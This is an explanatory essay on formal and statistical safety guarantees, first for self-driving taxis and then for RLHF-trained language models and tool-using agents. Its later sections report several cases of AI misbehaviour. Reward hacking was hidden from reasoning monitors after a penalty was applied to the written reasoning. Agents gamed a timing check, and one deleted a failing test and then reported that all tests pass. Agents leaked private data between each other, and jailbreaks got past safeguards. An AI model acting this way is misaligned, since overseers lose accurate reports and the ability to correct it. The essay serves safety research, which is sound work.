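Suppose a braking car is 30 to 31 metres from an obstacle, travels at 19 to 20 m/s and slows at 7 to 8 m/s². A tenth of a second later, its speed is between 18.2 and 19.3 m/s and its distance from the obstacle is between 28.0 and 29.1 metres. Its full stopping distance is at most 20² / (2 × 7), or about 28.6 metres, so it always stops at least 1.4 metres short of the obstacle. This proof covers every combination of starting distance, speed and braking within the ranges. If the brakes might deliver only 6 m/s², the car could need 33 metres to stop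 and the proof would fail.

In the first step, the range of possible distances widens from 1 metre to about 1.1 metres. Separate ranges for distance and speed also include combinations that cannot occur, and over many steps this excess can grow until the analysis fails to prove a true property. More precise shapes reduce the excess but take longer to compute. For a learned policy, each step also requires bounds on the network's output. Jang and Xiao found that methods that instead calculate the exact safe region on a grid are practical only up to about six variables.

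### What a clean test record supports

A test needs no mathematical model of the road, because the operator can run the taxi on the road itself. If the taxi breaks the rule with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Limit on the violation rate | Violation-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
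|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the last row would require 4.7 million trials. Bagci and colleagues, who use the exact version of this calculation, tested each policy on 200 missions per scenario. At that sample size, the upper bound stays below 5% only if a policy has four or fewer violations. Six violations, an observed rate of 3%, would give an upper bound of about 5.8%.

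For the bus rule, a trial is an encounter with a stopped bus. If the taxis meet one on every tenth trip, 3 million encounters require 30 million trips, or two and a half years at a million trips a month. Each software update changes the policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again. An operator who keeps the old results assumes that the update made no relevant difference, and the Waymo release of August 2025 shows that this assumption can be wrong.

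Such a test also rejects most good policies. A taxi that breaks the rule once in two million encounters, half the limit of one in a million, has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million encounters without a violation.

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions of later use. A thousand encounters with the same bus at the same corner may reveal little more than a single encounter would. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They infer that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles in the same conditions. By the formula above, the confidence in that limit is only 63%, and the 95% bound is three failures per million miles. They add that the inference may fail if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively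 around them.

A clean record can also come from avoidance. Bagci and colleagues point out that a learner that always stands down never violates a limit, but also never collects the 59 trials it would need to show that a useful plan is acceptable. Similarly, a taxi that chooses routes to avoid schools has a perfect record on the bus rule, but that record is no evidence of how it treats buses.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by testing components separately. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two redundant detectors, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². About 3,000 trials without a failure for each of two bus detectors would support a limit of one failure in a thousand for each, and so one in a million for both together. But if heavy spray blinds both detectors in one encounter in 100,000, the joint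 failure rate is at least ten times the calculated limit, and 3,000 trials would probably not reveal it.

### Why no finite sample is enough for "always"

The bus formula begins with "always" and has no end date. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that for objectives like this, no learning algorithm can give the field's standard guarantee, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), in every environment. A PAC guarantee requires that, after a number of samples the designer can calculate in advance, the learned policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ.

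Suppose an operator must choose between two software settings, one that never breaks the rule and one that breaks it with a tiny probability p on each trip. Over an endless future, the second is certain to break the rule, so only the first meets a requirement never to break it. If testing shows no violations, the operator can only guess which is which. With p at one in a million, a thousand trips with the second setting have only a 0.1% chance of producing a violation. More trips would help, but for any number of trips, some smaller p would make the difference just as hard to detect.

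Yang, Littman and Carbin make this precise with two environments that look the same until a rare transition occurs. To give the guarantee in both, an algorithm needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 5%, this is about 2,300 when p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million when it is one in a million. The number grows without limit as p approaches zero, and the designer doesn't know p. The full theorem states that a temporal-logic objective is learnable in this sense only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it.

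Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) reached a weaker version of the result at about the same time in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They also prove that no single discounted reward can rank policies correctly for a rule such as "never enter this state" under all transition probabilities. Suppose policy A breaks a rule at the first step in 2% of runs and never afterwards, while policy B has a 0.01% chance of breaking it at each step. B is certain to break the rule eventually, but with γ = 0.99 its expected discounted cost for the first violation is only about 0.01, half that of A.

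Several assumptions avoid the impossibility:

- **A limited horizon.** For one trip of 12,000 decisions, a fixed number of steps settles the bus rule, so the guarantee is possible. An event too rare to appear in a large sample is also unlikely to occur on that trip, though it may well occur somewhere in a fleet that makes a million trips a month.
- **Knowledge of the environment.** It is enough to know a minimum probability for every possible transition, or how many steps the environment takes to settle into a steady state.
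- **A best-effort guarantee.** The algorithm reports how far its policy may be from the best one. In the worst case this error is 1, which says nothing.
- **A different objective.** The designer can discount the future or relax the formula, but then the guarantee is for the relaxed rule.

The theorem allows for a system that obeys the rule forever. A shield with a complete model can ensure this because the model already includes every possible event, so none has to be inferred from samples.

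### What no certificate covers

Any proof, including the theorem behind a shield, assumes that its formula, model and labels are right, so other evidence has to show that they are.

| Question | Evidence that can help |
|---|---|
| Does the formula capture the law? | Review by lawyers, court decisions, situations in which two draft formulas disagree |
| Does the model match the road? | Brake tests, traffic recordings, monitoring in use |
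| Do the sensors report truly? | Field tests in which people check the labels independently |

Tests on real streets rely less on a model, but the questions about the formula and the sensors remain. Someone still has to decide what counts as a violation. If the operator scores the test with the taxi's own labels, an encounter in which the software missed the red lights counts as a trial without a violation.

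Readers cannot tell from the phrase "formally verified" how much a proof covers. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use the phrase for very different things and that verified systems can still have bugs.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose basing AI safety in general on certificates of this form. A *guaranteed safe* system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that provides a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

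They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. Testers can miss serious failures, and opponents may be better at finding harmful inputs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

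For a self-driving car, they suggest a rulebook like that of Censi and colleagues as the specification. The world model would be a set of traffic scenarios, partly written by experts and partly learned. Since nobody can predict people exactly, the model can allow each person a range of behaviours, and the proof must then hold for every behaviour in that range.

The main objection to such proofs is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a trip of 12,000 decisions, this lower bound is 98.8% for ε = 0.000001 but only 30% for ε = 0.0001.

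ε is hard to establish. A 99% guarantee per trip needs an ε of about 0.0000008. If the only evidence is driving in which the model made no error, the operator needs about 3.6 million steps of it, or 300 trips. But 300 trips with no violations would support the same 99% without any proof. A proof therefore saves effort only if engineers can check the model with less driving, such as by measuring brakes on a test track.

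Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI powerful enough to be a serious danger must be able to plan reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This is more convincing for advanced AI than for a taxi, which can break a traffic law without any elaborate plan. Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though they may still be false.

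Specifications become much harder to write as systems become more general. A traffic rule is relatively easy to formalise, whereas "never give harmful advice" would require a detailed model of the world and a definition of harm. If a system optimises strongly for an imperfect specification, it may also find the cases where the specification differs from what its writers intended.

### What cheaper proofs change

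Proofs about software used to take experts years. For example, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had the AI model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

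The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned 239 of its test programs into proofs. Each proof shows that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all.

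The proofs assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. The following week, Leip (2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for the more widely used x86 processors in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The proof covers the machine code, so it does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that an AI that writes proofs does not have to be trustworthy, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can then try again. He expects far more software to be worth verifying once proofs take little effort to produce.

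A taxi company could use this for the parts of its software that have a precise specification. For instance, it could prove that the compiled code of a shield always blocks the actions that its table forbids. This would rule out programming errors that disable a correctly designed shield. But a proof that the taxi's software never crashes would not show that the taxi stops for school buses.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. They cite an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI formalise a software package and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but say it does not establish that the code is correct.

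Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications, by criticising a draft or generating cases in which two drafts differ. For the two bus formulas, it could generate a case from the few seconds when the lights are already dark but the bus has not moved. A person would still have to look up what the law requires in those seconds.

### Monitoring the assumptions in use

A *run-time monitor* checks while the taxi drives whether the assumptions behind its certificate still hold, and in particular whether the model still fits the road. A shield only checks whether an action is safe according to that model. Dalrymple and colleagues want every automated driving system to have such monitors and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions and meets a smaller core specification.

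| Broken assumption | What a monitor can detect | Is there time to react? |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | The car slows less than expected | Only if the taxi has braked hard enough at a safe distance |
| Other cars stay below a given speed | A car exceeds that speed | Often, if the car is still far away |
| At least one detector sees the red lights | Nothing, if both miss them | No |
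| The formula matches current law | Nothing | No |

An alarm comes in time only if the backup system can still meet its specification from the current state. Suppose the backup must stop the taxi behind a bus and assumes the taxi can brake at only 2 m/s², as on ice. From 20 m/s, the taxi needs 100 metres to stop. If the monitor detects the ice when the taxi is 60 metres from the bus, the backup can no longer guarantee a stop, even though the monitor has worked correctly and the taxi has broken no rule.

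More sensitive monitors give earlier warnings but also more false alarms. If a monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, a fleet of 3,000 taxis in constant use would have more than a hundred false alarms an hour. If the backup action is to stop, each false alarm could block traffic. The designer can require several suspicious readings in a row before the taxi reacts, but at 20 m/s the taxi travels two metres further for each additional reading.

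## Language models trained under constraints

Developers of chatbots and office assistants use the same mathematics. A *language model* writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the user's prompt plus the answer so far, each action adds a token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the transition probabilities stay fixed, whereas in driving they can change with the weather. But constraint violations are harder to define than in driving. Software with reliable sensors can decide whether a taxi passed a stopped bus, but nobody has a formula for a harmful answer, so developers train another network to recognise one.

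### A cost learned from human judgements

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to give preferred answers higher scores, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* on the harm judgements. They then trained the language model to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. Both models scored only complete answers.

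This cost model gives harmless answers negative scores, so they can offset harmful ones and keep the average below the limit of zero. If 95 answers score −2 and five score +30, the average is −0.4, and the model meets its limit even though one answer in twenty is harmful. For the bus rule, a limit of zero would be a hard rule, because the number of illegal passes is never negative.

Later methods keep the two scores but use them differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates an answer. The paper also describes two related methods: SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead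 of the average.

### Errors in the cost model

All these methods depend on the cost model's scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in training the cost model on comparisons. When people compare two harmless answers, they still have to mark one as more harmful, and training raises that answer's score. Safe RLHF also uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, but the comparisons outnumber them. Five answers have five labels and ten possible comparisons. Pandit and colleagues construct a five-answer example in which a safe answer gets an unsafe score.

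They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to keywords. It classified a refusal as unsafe because the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Their own cost model is trained only on labels and matches human judgements of safety about 92% of the time.

That figure applies to a fixed set of answers. Training changes which answers the language model gives and rewards helpful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, so the error rate may rise.

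Perfect agreement with the labels would not mean that a model can tell lawful answers from unlawful ones. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose, but the law often depends on purpose. For example, a locksmith may lawfully learn to pick locks. Conversely, a polite sentence about a named person may be defamatory because it is false, and the text alone does not show whether it is false.

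### "High-confidence", "certifiable" and "almost sure"

Some successors of Safe RLHF come with theorems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF. Pandit and colleagues call their method "certifiable". *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which checks answers as the model writes them.

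| Method | What the theorem limits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | The average score from the learned cost model, with a stated confidence | Independent test prompts, and the same mix of prompts in use |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | The average learned cost, up to an excess of ε | Training finds an optimal policy, and the penalty is large enough |
| InferenceGuard | The total cost of each answer, with probability one | A given cost function that is never negative, and an exact solution |

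HC-RLHF is a Seldonian algorithm, like the method for insulin dosing. It tests the trained model's average cost on prompts it has set aside. Chittepu and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of returning a model that exceeds the limit, but this never happened in 30 trials on resampled data. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the theorem.

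However, the learned cost model also scored these trials. Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on comparisons, which determine the differences between scores but not their absolute values. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so a limit of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. They also had GPT-4 separately judge answers to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer as less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. This is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't limit how often the model gives a harmful answer.

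Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty weight λ and maximise

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d).

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R_max. If λ is at least R_max/ε, the penalty for exceeding the budget by more than ε is larger than any possible gain in reward, so the best policy never does it. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same holds if λ is at least 2R_max/ε. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without calculating R_max, and they state that their method enforces safety on average, not for each answer.

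InferenceGuard does aim to limit each answer, by applying Sauté RL's running budget as the answer is generated. The practical version again uses a finite penalty, and a learned critic helps it choose among candidate continuations. Although the paper's title includes the words "almost surely", the measured safety rate was 100% only on Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. On Alpaca-7B it was 91.04%, so about one answer in eleven was still unsafe.

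None of these theorems refers to a law, since each holds for whatever cost function it is given.

### Users who search for weaknesses

Some users deliberately look for prompts that defeat a model's constraint, whereas changes in traffic are not usually meant to make a taxi fail. These prompts, called *jailbreaks*, may present a harmful request as fiction or role-play. Chittepu and colleagues say that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and use. They also say that users may rephrase their requests to evade detection.

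A jailbreak that succeeds 40% of the time but makes up only one in 10,000 test prompts adds just 0.004 percentage points to the average rate of harmful answers. Once someone publishes it, other users can use it in every prompt and get harmful answers 40% of the time.

Users can also repeat a request until a rare harmful answer appears. A limit that held for every prompt would be much stronger, but nobody can list every prompt in advance the way an operator might list a taxi's districts. Pandit and colleagues do not enforce the limit on every answer because they expect that doing so would make training brittle.

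### When the penalty reaches only what the model writes

A model can also learn to reduce its measured violations without behaving better. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

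According to the results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

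In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This was one small run, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere, but it shows how a constraint can appear to work while the model's conduct gets worse. If the cost function counts only the violations that a model mentions, C(π) can fall below the budget while the true number of violations rises, and a theorem about C(π) would still be correct.

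### Agents under pressure to finish a task

An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files, run commands or send messages. Its rules often make its task harder. *Why do models task game* studies this mainly with DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one test, an agent has to make a dashboard's charts appear in under 150 milliseconds, and a script measures the result, so the agent has a reason to satisfy the script without properly improving the dashboard. The article suggests that such behaviour may be related to a simpler fault, giving confident answers about a software tool that does not exist, but does not settle the cause.

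Other tests check whether agents keep information private while they work. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) replayed 4,979 recorded runs from the AgentLeak benchmark with different checks and counted how often forbidden information leaked. In each run, several agents worked together on a task in healthcare, finance, law or business.

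| Where the check applied | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory | Any leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final answers only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| All three places | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

With a filter on final answers, a user would see a leak in only about 3% of runs, even though information leaked somewhere in more than two thirds of all runs. A cost model that scores only the final answer, as in Safe RLHF, would also miss leaks outside that answer.

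### How a rule gets lost

Li and colleagues use the term *constraint drift* for cases where a rule given to an agent at the start no longer governs its later actions. This can easily happen with language agents, because they summarise and reword their instructions. A summary may turn an order not to delete files outside one folder into "clean up irrelevant files". An agent with permission to read a configuration file may ask another agent to inspect it, and the second agent may take this as permission to edit it. Pressure to finish can also cause drift, as when an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass.

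A taxi's shield does not have this problem, because its formula stays the same however many components pass messages to each other. Li and colleagues propose something similar for agents. They store each critical rule outside the conversation, with a version number and a digital signature, and check every critical action before it takes effect:

1. Work out what the action would read, change, delete or disclose.
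2. Check that the agent is using the current version of the rules and that its delegated permission covers the action.
3. Check the effects against each rule and against labels on sensitive data.
4. Carry out or block the action, and record the decision.

For example, the checker could let a coding agent repair a login file but block a command that deletes the login test.

The guarantee is that every critical action an agent carries out has passed these checks. This holds only if no critical action can bypass the checker and the checker correctly identifies each action's effects. The second condition is hard to meet for an arbitrary computer program, which may do something different from what its name suggests. When an action's effects are uncertain, Li and colleagues recommend isolating it or asking a person.

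The checker also differs from a shield because it evaluates each action separately, while a shield permits an action only if a permitted action will remain afterwards. In a longer task, the checker might therefore let an agent cancel an old password and then block every way to set a new one.

The replay tested the flow of information and the records of decisions, but not delegation, and the recorded agents could not react when the checker removed information. Li and colleagues compared several policies for removing information. The strictest prevented every forbidden disclosure but also removed everything the agents were allowed to report. The best kept all the permitted information, with a forbidden exposure rate of 1.7%. That was within the researchers' 2% limit, but it would not satisfy a rule that allows no forbidden disclosures.

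### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws and to refuse illegal acts even when their users order them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with public power.

Suppose a taxi company tells an office agent to keep its official count of traffic violations low. California requires the company to forward each police notice to the DMV within 72 hours. An agent that only follows orders might withhold some notices, which a law-following agent would refuse to do.

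The proposal would give agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for this in existing law but doubts that developers can make compliance last. An agent might obey the law during an evaluation and break it when oversight weakens. Google's result shows that training can remove the signs of misconduct without removing the misconduct, though it does not show an agent deliberately deceiving its evaluators.

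A critic commenting on an earlier version of the proposal, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, raises another objection, asking whether it would be better to encode what people want than to encode the law. The critic argues that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This is less convincing when the user wants the illegal act, as the taxi company does. The proposal's author replies that agents need to follow only a defined set of laws, since following all of them would be hard and unnecessary.

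Someone would still have to choose that set and translate it into a form a machine can check. The 72-hour rule is precise, but a checker that only blocks actions cannot enforce it, because the company breaks it by doing nothing. The software would also need to track the deadline and send the notice itself. For laws that depend on intent or reasonable care, developers would probably have to use a learned judge. If they trained an agent against that judge with Safe RLHF, the constraint would limit only the agent's average score for illegality.
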